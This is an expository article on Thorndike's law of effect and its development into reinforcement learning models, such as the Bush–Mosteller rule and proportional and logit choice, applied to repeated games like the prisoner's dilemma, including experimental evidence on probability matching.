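# The Law of Effect and Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Games

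## What a learning rule in a repeated game is

The law of effect is the principle that a response becomes more likely in a given situation if it brings satisfaction there, and less likely if it brings discomfort. The psychologist Edward Thorndike drew it from experiments with animals at the end of the nineteenth century. In the 1950s mathematical psychologists turned it into equations for choice probabilities, which economists and sociologists later applied to repeated games. In a repeated game, players face the same kind of decision repeatedly, and each player's result depends on what the others do. For example, two shops on the same street that set their prices every week are playing a repeated game. In this literature, reinforcement learning means any rule by which players adjust their behaviour using only their own past actions and the payoffs those actions brought.

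A player in a repeated game may be learning about someone who is also learning, so each player's adjustments change what the other has to adjust to. An animal in a laboratory box doesn't face this problem, because the box stays the same. Most of the subject's difficulty comes from this mutual adjustment, and describing it takes a few tools from game theory.

### One prisoner's dilemma

A stage game is the game that the players play in every round. It consists of the players, a set of actions for each, and a table of payoffs for every combination of actions. The example throughout is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

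| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pure strategy in the stage game is one of the two actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the two actions, such as "cooperate with probability 0.7". Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give the examples of an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs.

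If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting therefore earns one unit more whether the other player cooperates, defects, or randomizes between the two. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced this kind of equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Holt and Roth explain that if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. Mutual cooperation fails this test because each player, on hearing the other's announcement, would switch to defection and get 4. Some games have no equilibrium in pure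 strategies. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half.

Holt and Roth recount that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment at the Rand Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, later added the story of the two prisoners. Players in the Rand experiment often cooperated to some degree, as players have in many experiments since.

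### Playing it again

In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game round after round. The history at any point is the list of every player's actions so far. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (2014) defines a repeated-game strategy as a function that assigns an action to every possible history, so a player's action can depend on earlier play. For example, a player using a trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) credits Robert Aumann with showing that rational players can sustain cooperation this way.

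In the 4-3-1-0 game, a player who defects against a trigger strategy gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, and two players with trigger strategies are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. More generally, a family of results known as the folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Equilibrium analysis therefore leaves many outcomes possible, and it does not explain how two people would come to expect the same one.

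Rational players need not coordinate their expectations, even if each knows that the other is rational. But in experiments, play after several rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first round, which suggests that experience helps move players toward equilibrium. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives this as a main motive for studying learning.

A learning rule is also more compact than a complete strategy, because it needs only a few numbers. One round of the dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, and a complete strategy has to prescribe an action after each of them.

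### Memory, choice and updating

A learning rule is a recipe that turns a player's past experience into choice probabilities for the next round. It has three parts:

1. what the player carries over from earlier rounds;
2. how this memory becomes a probability for each action;
3. how a new payoff changes the memory.

The memory is often a list of propensities, numbers that express how strongly the player is inclined to take each action. *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) calls them attractions. The propensities start from the player's initial predispositions, change with payoffs, and determine the choice probabilities.

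In *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994), a player remembers even less, carrying over only the current mixed strategy. The learning rule is a function *L*(α, *a*, *f*, *F*) that takes the current mixed strategy α, the action *a* just taken, the payoff *f* it earned and the player's aspiration level *F*, and returns the mixed strategy for the next round. The aspiration level is the payoff that separates outcomes the player finds satisfactory from the rest. With an aspiration level of 2 in the example game, payoffs of 4 and 3 are satisfactory, and payoffs of 1 and 0 are not.

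The updating step can take many forms. A player can add each payoff to a running total for the action that earned it, keep an average payoff for each action, or shift probability towards actions that do well and away from those that do badly. Bendor and colleagues point out that each variation produces different dynamics, and they do not claim that theirs is inherently better.

### From propensities to probabilities

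Suppose a player's propensity is 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection. Under proportional choice, the probability of an action is its share of the total:

P(cooperate) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

Under logit choice, the player's propensities first go through an exponential function:

P(cooperate) = e^(3β) / (e^(3β) + e^(β))

The parameter β, which is zero or positive, measures how sharply the player responds to differences in propensity. At β = 0 the player cooperates with probability 0.5. At β = 1 the probability is 0.88, and at β = 5 it is above 0.9999, so the player almost always takes the action with the higher propensity.

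Proportional choice depends on the ratio of the propensities, while logit choice depends on their difference. Adding 10 to both propensities, which raises them from 3 and 1 to 13 and 11, lowers the first action's probability from 0.75 to 0.54 under proportional choice but leaves it at 0.88 under logit choice with β = 1. Doubling the original propensities to 6 and 2 leaves the probability at 0.75 under proportional choice but raises it to 0.98 under logit choice. Because proportional choice uses ratios, it doesn't work with negative propensities. A modeller who uses it therefore has to shift all payoffs above zero, and the size of the shift affects the prediction. Logit choice works with negative propensities, but β depends on the units of the payoffs.

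The difference between proportional and logit choice grows with experience if the propensities are running totals. If the player with propensities of 3 and 1 defects and earns 4, the propensities become 3 and 5, and under proportional choice the probability of defection rises from 0.25 to 0.63. Much later, with totals of 300 and 100, the same payoff raises it only from 0.25 to 0.257, so learning slows as the totals grow. With those same totals, logit choice with β = 1 would put the odds against defection at e²⁰⁰ to one, and the player would in effect never defect again. Modellers can avoid this by using averages or by letting old payoffs fade, as Camerer and Ho do with discount rates.

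### Why the choice is random

These choice probabilities do not require people to randomize deliberately. Bendor and colleagues interpret them as relative inclinations and assume that factors outside the model determine the actual choice. Fudenberg and Levine review a derivation of the logit formula along these lines. In each round, every action receives a private random shock, representing mood or distraction, and the player takes whichever action then looks best. If the shocks are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. The player then makes "mistakes" less often as payoff differences grow.

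A player who learns only from payoffs received has to try an action to find out what it is worth. If the player keeps a running total of the payoffs from each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to their totals, the player will never stop trying any of them. A neglected action's total does not fall, and the sum of all totals grows at most linearly with the number of rounds *t*, so the action's probability shrinks no faster than roughly 1/*t*. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, the player will return to the action infinitely often.

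Theorists also model players' errors as trembles, which are small random disturbances to a player's action, aspiration or state. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) have the player take the unintended action with probability ε, so if ε = 0.001, someone fully inclined to cooperate still defects about once in a thousand rounds. Bendor and colleagues use a more drastic tremble, in which the player occasionally restarts from a randomly drawn mixed strategy, as if the player had forgotten everything or been replaced by a newcomer. In some games, being predictable also puts a player at a disadvantage. Fudenberg and Levine note that for any deterministic rule in matching pennies, one can construct an opponent who wins every round.

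### What a player has to know

Learning rules differ widely in the information a player needs to follow them. Reinforcement learning requires the least. The player needs to know which action they took and what payoff it earned, but not the payoff table, the other player's actions, or even that there is another player.

Other rules also use foregone payoffs, meaning what the unchosen actions would have earned in that round. Camerer and Ho's rule has a parameter that weights these hypothetical payoffs relative to real ones. The player still does not need to see what others did if someone reports what each action would have earned.

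Belief learning demands more of players, who predict what others will do from their past actions and respond to that prediction. In fictitious play, the best-known version, the prediction is roughly the frequency of each past action. According to Bendor and colleagues, players must know their own payoff function, form beliefs from observed choices, and calculate a best response.

In the 4-3-1-0 game, the same history can give a player reason to cooperate or to defect, depending on what information the player uses. Suppose that in twenty rounds both players cooperated ten times and both defected ten times. A player who averages only the payoffs received finds that cooperation earned 3 and defection 1, and so has reason to cooperate. A player who also counts foregone payoffs finds that cooperating in every round would have averaged 1.5 (half 3s and half 0s) and defecting in every round 2.5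 (half 4s and half 1s), and so has reason to defect.

In *Learning in Network Games*, Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2017) tested which information people want by charging a small price for it. Participants sat in networks of eight and played a four-action game with their neighbours for 20 rounds. It was an anti-coordination game, in which neighbours do best by choosing different actions. In the treatments where participants had to request everything, about half asked for their own past payoffs, and about half asked for their immediate neighbours' past actions. They requested their neighbours' payoffs, which they would need in order to copy the most successful neighbour, only 8 to 12 percent of the time. When information was free, participants requested nearly everything nearly always. Either reinforcement learning or a best response to the neighbours' last actions best described most participants'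 decisions, and people with more neighbours leaned towards reinforcement. The study covers one type of game, and people might learn differently in a dilemma, but it is fairly direct evidence that some people learn from their own payoffs even when they could cheaply find out more.

### The same partner or a new one

Under fixed matching, players meet the same partners in every round. Under random matching, they draw new partners each round from a larger group. Fudenberg and Levine explain that theorists of belief learning often assume anonymous random matching in a large population because nobody can then expect to influence a future opponent, so it makes sense for players to treat others' behaviour as given and consider only the current round.

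With a fixed partner, a player's actions affect how the partner plays later. If one player switches from cooperation to defection, the partner's payoff drops from 3 to 0, the partner adjusts, and that adjustment affects the first player's later payoffs. Bendor and colleagues argue that this feedback allows simple learners to keep cooperating, and that cooperation could not survive in the long run under random matching, because a lone defector would keep the gains. The second claim seems too strong in general, because some cooperation can persist in Vega-Redondo and Palomino's model of random matching if players respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction. In that model, a large population is rematched every period, dissatisfied players switch actions, and everyone shares an aspiration level that follows a population statistic such as the average payoff.

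### The limit, the path and the evidence

Researchers ask where a learning rule leads if play continues forever, what path it takes on the way, and whether people follow it. The first two answers can differ greatly. Izquierdo and colleagues study the 4-3-1-0 dilemma with two players who have an aspiration level of 2 and adjust their choice probabilities after each payoff at a speed set by a learning rate. Without trembles, play is certain to converge to mutual cooperation. At a learning rate of 0.5, both players are almost sure to be cooperating after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, most simulated players still cooperate only about 37 percent of the time after 2,097,152 rounds. A theorem about the limit is correct at both rates, but at the slower rate it doesn't describe anything an experimenter could observe.

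Different rules often predict the same choices, which also makes it hard to establish whether people follow a given rule. Fudenberg and Levine cite Timothy Salmon's finding that experimental data have little power to distinguish learning models, and Nathaniel Wilcox's finding that treating all participants as one average person can determine the conclusions. When Kovářík and colleagues estimated learning rules from choices alone, they accepted rules that participants could not have been using, because those participants had never looked at the necessary information. They also cite an estimate that fitting a rule to a single person becomes reasonably precise only after about 500 rounds, 25 times as many as their own participants played.

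## Thorndike's puzzle boxes and the law of effect, 1898 to the 1940s

The reinforcement rules that economists and sociologists apply to repeated games descend from experiments Thorndike ran in the late 1890s, in which hungry cats tried to get out of boxes. He ran them partly because the animal psychology of the time irritated him. Writers such as George Romanes had collected stories of clever pets and concluded that a cat can reason out how a door latch works. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) complained that everyone hears about the dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, while nobody reports the hundreds that get lost. He wanted to watch ordinary animals face the same problem many times.

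### The boxes

Thorndike shut a hungry animal in a box, left food in sight outside, and timed how long the animal took to escape. He used twelve cats, three dogs and a number of chicks. The chicks were too delicate to starve, so he relied on their dislike of being alone and put other chicks outside. A typical cat box was about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high. A cat could open the door of box A by clawing, biting or rubbing against a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor. Other boxes had a button to turn or a thumb latch to press, and one required three separate acts. If a cat was still inside after ten or fifteen minutes, Thorndike usually took it out without feeding it.

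On its first trial, a cat typically clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until it happened to hit whatever opened the box. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A the first time, then 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28. On its last six trials, 19 to 24, it took 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds. Its times fluctuated throughout, but the average fell from 64 seconds over the first six trials to 7 over the last six.

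Thorndike took this gradual decline as evidence against reasoning. If a cat had worked out how the door opened, its escape times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. He found sudden drops only where the act was very simple, and there a single success could have fixed the habit without reasoning. Some cats got worse. Cat 6 escaped from the thumb-latch box on each of its first ten trials, then failed on four of the last five. Thorndike also built a box that he opened whenever the cat licked itself. Cats learned to do this although licking has no sensible connection with a door, and over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue.

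The argument is weaker for some boxes than for others. In one box, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so even a clever cat would have had to start by pulling at things. But a clever cat would not have forgotten how to escape after ten successes, so the relapses seem to deserve more weight than the slopes of the curves.

### The law as Thorndike wrote it

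Thorndike did not name his principle at first. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) dates the first printed use of the phrase "law of effect" to 1905. The best-known statement of the law is from 1911, and each of its clauses matters for later models.

Thorndike's law of effect describes how, among "several responses made to the same situation", some win out over others. The animal must already be making these responses. Those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection and makes the response less likely. Both effects hold only "other things being equal". The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection is strengthened or weakened.

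Thorndike's law of effect holds other things being equal, and one of those things is the delay between response and result. He imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after the cat turned a button. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last. He also thought learning depended on how closely the animal attended to what it did and how readily a given response connects with a given situation.

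In the 4-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, the last clause implies that a payoff of 4 strengthens defection more than a payoff of 3 strengthens cooperation. But the law does not specify whether a payoff of 1 is a small satisfaction, which would make two players who both defect a little more inclined to defect, or a discomfort, which would make them less inclined to. An aspiration level determines which it is.

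Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a response. He made the strengthening proportional to how often the animal had given the response in that situation, and to how vigorous and prolonged the connection had been. The two laws can conflict, since a mildly satisfying response that an animal makes often may end up stronger than a very satisfying one that it makes rarely. Modellers of games use a similar idea called inertia, a tendency to repeat the last action regardless of its payoff.

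### Thorndike changes his mind

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to the study of learning, mostly with human participants, and the results led him to admit, "I was wrong." Hearst describes the experiment that most damaged the law of exercise. Blindfolded people tried to draw a four-inch line hundreds of times without hearing how they had done. If repetition strengthened responses, the lengths they drew most often at the start should have become more common, but they did not. When people heard the actual length of each line, they improved. Thorndike concluded that repetition mattered mainly because it allowed the results of a response to affect learning.

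He then also gave up the half of the law of effect that dealt with punishment. In experiments with chicks, one of three alleys led to a minute of freedom, food and company, and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement. Reward reliably made a chick more likely to choose an alley again, while punishment had little effect. The comparison was hardly fair, since the punishment was mild relative to the reward. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the trials, later recalled another problem. After a punishment, chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley, and the experimenters didn't count those trials.

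The evidence from people came largely from word tests. *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning* (Lahey and Verplanck, 1970) describes the most cited of these. Participants saw 200 Spanish words, each with five English words, and guessed which was the translation. The experimenter said "right" or "wrong" after each guess. People repeated guesses called wrong about one time in five, the rate expected by chance, and Thorndike inferred that "wrong" had no effect.

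Thorndike's inference holds only if people who hear nothing also repeat their guesses one time in five. John Tilton tested this by running a group without any feedback, and found that they repeated their guesses slightly more often than chance. Against that baseline, a single "wrong" cut the repetition of an incorrect answer by about 11 percent, a real but weak effect. Lahey and Verplanck repeated the comparison with 48 students and German words. Again, people who heard nothing became more likely to repeat their choices, as the law of exercise would predict. People repeated choices followed by "wrong" at the chance level, as Thorndike had found, and so less often than choices followed by silence. Oddly, they also repeated choices followed by "right" less often than those followed by silence. Silence is evidently not a neutral baseline, so it is hard to say how much effect either word had.

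Thorndike's general claim about punishment did not hold up well. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, lists experiments in which punishment, usually electric shock, improved learning in animals from earthworms to humans. He concludes that punishment works in some situations some of the time. Its effect depends on how strong the punishment is, with strong shocks helping most in simple tasks, and on how strong the response was to begin with. J. M. Stephens found that "wrong" clearly weakened strong responses but not weak ones. The guesses in Thorndike's word tests were probably weak responses, and a guess already close to chance has little room to fall.

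In the word tests, "right" also gave more information than "wrong", because "right" identified the correct word and "wrong" left four candidates. This difference disappears in a game with only two actions, because a player who gives up one must take the other. The word tests are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to bad payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma.

A learning rule still has to specify what failure does, and this can affect where play ends up. Suppose two players with an aspiration level of 2 both defect and get 1 each. If failure weakens the action that led to it, both become more likely to cooperate in the next round. If failure leaves the action's strength unchanged, they are no more likely to cooperate than before. The psychologists who wrote the law as equations in the 1950s had to specify which effect failure would have.

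### Is the law circular?

If "satisfying" means only "whatever gets repeated", the law of effect amounts to the claim that animals repeat what they repeat. Postman mockingly paraphrased it as "The animal does what it does because it does it", though he granted that this was probably not entirely fair. Thorndike had defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to bring about or keep, and an annoying one as one that it commonly avoids and abandons. Postman complained that Thorndike and his colleagues never used this definition to check their rewards and punishments independently, and just assumed that hearing "right" was satisfying.

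Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered with a story about a Martian who knows nothing about pleasure or hunger and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but later it almost always turns right. The Martian notes what happens after a right turn: the rat is closer to a green wall, its body has twisted to the right, it is in a box with knots in the wood, it is nearer the North Pole and nearer a dynamo across the campus, and it finds sunflower seeds. By changing these one at a time, the Martian discovers that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns, and only if the rat hasn't eaten recently.

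So far the Martian knows one fact about one maze. It next tests whether the seeds also strengthen other responses, such as pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. If they do, the Martian can predict their effect on a response that nobody has yet tested. Under what Meehl called the Weak Law of Effect, every reinforcer strengthens all the responses an animal can learn. The law would be false if someone found a reward that strengthened one learnable response and not another, though Meehl allowed for exceptions with an identifiable cause. For example, a very hungry cat will probably never learn to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, because it will eat the liver first. Meehl's Strong Law adds that all learned strengthening requires such a reinforcer, which he called a "rash inductive leap".

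Meehl's answer seems to meet the charge of circularity for rewards such as food or money, because a researcher can establish in other settings that people will work for them. It helps less with aspiration levels. A modeller who sees a player abandon an action, infers that the payoff must have fallen below the player's aspiration, and then cites the aspiration to explain the switch is reasoning in a circle again. The modeller can avoid this as the Martian does, by estimating the aspiration from one set of choices and using it to predict another.

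### Learning what leads to what

In Thorndike's theory, the animal connects a situation with a response. The reward strengthens this connection but is not part of it. Hearst explains that the animal comes to feel like making that response in that situation but does not learn to expect anything.

The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that animals learn more than this. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end, and the rats improved only slightly. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along. They had apparently learned the layout earlier, without a reward, and used it once they had a reason to. A defender of the Strong Law can reply that something else in the maze was rewarding. By Meehl's standard, that reply is legitimate only if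 the defender can show that the hidden reward also strengthens behavior in some other setting.

Tolman also used punishment to challenge the law. With Calvin Hall and E. P. Bretnall, he gave people electric shocks for correct choices, which should have slowed their learning if the law were true. Postman reports that these shocks made no significant difference, while shocks for wrong choices slowed learning. Tolman, Hall and Bretnall called their article a "disproof" of the law and argued that the shock drew attention to a choice. Later results were less consistent. Karl Muenzinger first found that shocks for right and wrong responses were equally effective, then found that shocks for wrong responses were less effective. The strength of the shock also mattered a good deal.

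More direct evidence came decades later from outcome-devaluation experiments. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed less, even though no food was given during the test. Nothing bad had ever followed a press, so a simple connection between lever and pressing cannot explain the change, and the rats must have known that pressing produced the food. After long training, however, rats often kept pressing, much as Thorndike's theory predicts.

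People in repeated games can presumably do at least as much as the rats. If an experimenter announces that each player will now lose 5 from mutual defection, a player who knows which actions lead to which outcomes can choose differently at once, whereas a pure reinforcement learner must first experience the new payoff. The law of effect is therefore safest as a description of how choices shift while the payoffs stay the same.

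### Do people have to notice?

Thorndike believed that rewards act on people automatically, whether or not they understand what is happening. To show this, he asked people to pick whichever of two cards had the longer lines. The lines were equal, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot on it. Hearst reports that Thorndike excluded the people who caught on. The rest insisted they were judging length, yet they got much better at choosing the card with the blot. In another version, an experimenter murmured agreement whenever someone preferred a Christmas card with gold on it, and many people came to choose gold consistently.

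The exclusion is the weak point, because it is hard to find out what somebody noticed, and people may act on a hunch they don't report. Hearst notes that researchers now seriously question whether learning without awareness occurs in many experiments of this kind. If it doesn't, rewarded choices still become more common, but partly because people have guessed the rule. Experiments that began in the 1950s tested a related question on pairs of people who did not know they had a partner.

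In 2025 the cognitive scientist Anne Collins proposed that two other processes explain human reward learning in tasks where people find out by trial and error which key goes with which picture. Working memory holds what recently worked for a few pictures at a time, while a slower habit process strengthens whatever response the person made, including mistakes. Because memory guides people towards correct responses, habit mostly repeats correct responses, and the combination looks like gradual learning from reward. On this account the law of effect describes people's choices well enough, but the habit process is closer to the law of exercise that Thorndike gave up. The account also implies that people with too much to keep track of will tend to repeat their errors.

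## The law becomes an equation for choice probabilities, 1950 to 1970

Thorndike's law states that satisfaction makes a response more likely, but not how much more likely. In 1950 the psychologist William Estes published "Toward a statistical theory of learning", and a year later Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published two articles with a similar aim. Suppes (1992), in *Estes' Statistical Learning Theory*, dates a new era in the study of learning from Estes's article. Clark Hull had already tried to build a quantitative theory on unobservable quantities such as habit and drive, but Suppes thought it impossible to derive new numerical predictions from it. Estes, Bush and Mosteller mainly tried to predict the probability of a response, and they kept the mathematics simple enough to calculate it.

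### Stimulus sampling

Estes treated the learner's surroundings as a large collection of small elements, each connected to one response. On each trial, the learner notices a random sample of these elements. The probability of a response is the proportion of the sample connected to it. Once the learner finds out which response was correct, the whole sample becomes connected to that response.

Suppose there are 100 elements, 40 of them connected to "left", and the learner notices ten at a time. A typical sample contains four "left" elements, so the learner goes left with probability 0.4. If left is correct, the other six elements in the sample switch, and 46 of the 100 are connected to "left". In general, if the learner samples a fraction θ of the elements, a probability of *p* rises on average to *p* + θ(1 − *p*). Learning gradually slows because fewer elements remain to be switched.

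### The Bush–Mosteller rule

Bush and Mosteller reached much the same equation without the elements. They applied it directly to the probability *p* of the action just taken:

- after success, *p* becomes *p* + *a*(1 − *p*)
- after failure, *p* becomes (1 − *b*)*p*

The step sizes *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. A success raises *p* by a fraction *a* of the gap between *p* and 1, and a failure lowers *p* by a fraction *b* of its value. With two actions, the other action gets the remaining probability. The rule does not define success, which in the experiments of the 1950s was usually food or a correct answer. Later modellers of games used an aspiration level to separate success from failure.

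Here are five trials for a player with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, who starts out equally likely to go left or right:

| Trial | Action and result | Calculation | New probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, success | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.600 |
| 2 | Left, success | 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.680 |
| 3 | Left, failure | 0.9 × 0.68 | 0.612 |
| 4 | Right, success | 1 − (0.388 + 0.2 × 0.612) | 0.490 |
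| 5 | Right, failure | 1 − 0.9 × 0.510 | 0.541 |

The second success adds less than the first because the probability is already closer to 1. Atkinson and Calfee (1963), in *Mathematical Learning Theory*, show that *n* successes in a row raise the probability from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ. Ten successes would take this player from 0.5 to 0.95. The order of events also matters, because recent results count for more. From 0.5, a success followed by a failure leads to 0.54, while a failure followed by a success leads to 0.56.

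A Bush–Mosteller player remembers only its current choice probabilities. Merrill Flood, who helped run the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, described this assumption soon after it appeared, in *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (1952). The next probabilities depend only on the present ones, the response made and the event that followed. A player at 0.54 after two trials therefore reacts to the next success exactly as a player at 0.54 after two thousand trials does. When players keep running totals of their payoffs, by contrast, each new payoff changes their probabilities less as the totals grow.

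The rule as written also does not depend on the size of a reward. Estes and Suppes, in *Foundations of Linear Models*, preferred this because they thought of reinforcement as something that either happens or doesn't. In their version, a larger reward makes a step more likely, not larger. On average this has the same effect as a larger step, since a full step half the time moves the probability as far as a half step every time. The economist John Cross later let larger payoffs move the probability further instead.

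### A smooth curve from sudden learners

Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied their equations to dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, rats in a T-shaped maze, and people learning words or choosing between two options. But a good fit to an average learning curve is weak evidence that any individual learns gradually.

Atkinson and Calfee explain why with a task in which people learn whether each of 18 Greek letters goes with 1 or 2. If each study trial closes 40 percent of the gap between the chance of a correct answer and certainty, that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.82 for every letter after two trials. People might instead learn each letter completely or not at all, with a 40 percent chance of learning it on each trial. After two trials they would know 64 percent of the letters and guess the rest, so they would also answer 82 percent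 correctly.

The two accounts predict different results if people take the test twice without learning anything in between. Gradual learners would get a given letter right both times with probability 0.82², or 0.67. All-or-none learners would do so with probability 0.73, because they never miss the letters they know. Gordon Bower made comparisons of this kind on data from a similar task. Atkinson and Estes (1962), in *Stimulus Sampling Theory*, report that the all-or-none model came closer to the data in 18 of 20 comparisons. At least for memorizing pairs, the Bush–Mosteller rule seems to describe the average across people better than it describes any individual. The same doubt applies to repeated games, where a group's gradual move towards cooperation could consist of many sudden changes of mind.

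### Why the rule predicts probability matching

In the task that contributed most to the new theories, a person guesses on each trial which of two lights will come on, then sees which one does. The left light comes on with probability 0.7 whatever the person guesses.

Let *p* be the probability of guessing left, and suppose that success and failure have equal steps, *a* = *b* = θ. If the left light comes on, a person who guessed left has succeeded and becomes more likely to guess left again. A person who guessed right has failed, and so also becomes more likely to guess left, by the same amount. Only the light matters:

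- with probability 0.7, *p* becomes *p* + θ(1 − *p*)
- with probability 0.3, *p* becomes (1 − θ)*p*

The average of these is *p* + θ(0.7 − *p*), so the average *p* moves a fraction θ of the remaining distance to 0.7 on each trial. With θ = 0.1 and a start at 0.5, it reaches 0.63 after ten trials and 0.68 after twenty. An individual's *p* keeps fluctuating because each light changes it.

Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, define probability matching as choosing each option in proportion to how often it is correct. This is a poor way to guess. If left is correct on 70 percent of trials, a person who guesses left 70 percent of the time is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of trials, while someone who always guesses left is right on 70 percent.

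Exact matching depends on success and failure moving the probability by equal steps. If failure moves it half as far as success does, and both steps are small, the average settles near 0.77. If only failures have an effect, it settles near 0.60.

Stimulus sampling also leads to matching, but its simplest version predicts that a learner always repeats a correct guess. In *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I. The Theory*, Suppes and Atkinson (1959) work through a learner with only one element, which is connected to either left or right. If the learner guesses left and is correct, the element was already connected to left and stays connected, so the learner is certain to guess left next time. Suppes and Atkinson admitted that this prediction was sure to be rejected. With a second element, the learner is no longer certain to repeat a correct guess, and the model still gives matching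 at 0.7.

### What people do

People did match, at least at first. Koehler and James name experiments by Grant, Hake and Hornseth in 1951 and by Goodnow in 1955 as among the earliest to find matching. Economists found this behaviour odd, though it seemed to confirm the learning theorists' numerical prediction.

Longer experiments weakened the case for probability matching. *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) summarizes the older literature as showing that people match after 100 or 200 trials and then slowly move towards the better choice. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy gave people large financial incentives, regular feedback on their performance and extensive practice. All three helped, and large proportions of the participants ended up with the best strategy. By contrast, a learner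 with equal steps would stay at 0.7 on average however long the experiment went on.

The form of the payment also matters. Bereby-Meyer and Erev had people make 500 guesses about events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A correct guess was always worth 4 points more than a wrong one, but participants chose the more likely event less often if they earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one than if they earned 2 and lost 2, or earned 0 and lost 4. The presence of losses alone doesn't explain why some groups learned faster. When Erev and colleagues used payoffs of 6 and 2, and of −2 and −6, they found no significant difference between the two groups, and both did about as badly as the 4-and-0 group. A learning rule that uses only whether a guess was right or wrong can't explain these results unless its step sizes change with the payoffs.

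A more basic problem is that people match even when they have nothing to learn. Koehler and James hid a coin under either the green or the red cup in each of ten pairs, and told participants that a die with seven green faces and three red ones had determined which. Participants made all ten guesses before seeing any result, so no guess could have been rewarded or punished. The two most common answers were still seven greens and ten greens. When Koehler and James then described both strategies, over 40 percent of those who had matched said that guessing green every time would earn more. Koehler and James think people expect seven greens and three reds and guess accordingly, without considering the alternative.

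In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of this kind of insight from that of experience. A hundred students guessed 300 rolls of a die that they knew had seven sides of one colour and three of another. Some first got a hint that compared the two strategies, and some saw the result of each roll. In the first 50 rolls, the hint raised guesses of the more common colour from 77 to 83 percent, while seeing the results had no clear effect. By the last 50 rolls, the hint no longer made a significant difference, but students who saw the results guessed the more common colour 87 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for those who did not.

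The students changed their guesses after seeing the rolls, although the results told them nothing new about the odds. This is some of the better evidence here for the law of effect, and the same task also counts against the equal-step rule. A Bush–Mosteller learner would choose the more common colour about 87 percent of the time if failures had roughly a fifth of the effect of successes. The students' average could also come from a mix of students who always chose that colour and students who still matched the odds. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen find that a sizable fraction of people randomize across quite different kinds of decision, even where one option is plainly better.

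### What happens if failure teaches nothing

In Thorndike's later law of effect, rewards change behavior but punishments do not. The Bush–Mosteller rule expresses this by setting *b* to zero, so that only successes change *p*. In the guessing task, *p* then rises on average by 0.4*ap*(1 − *p*) per trial. This amount is positive whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, so *p* keeps rising on average and does not settle at 0.7.

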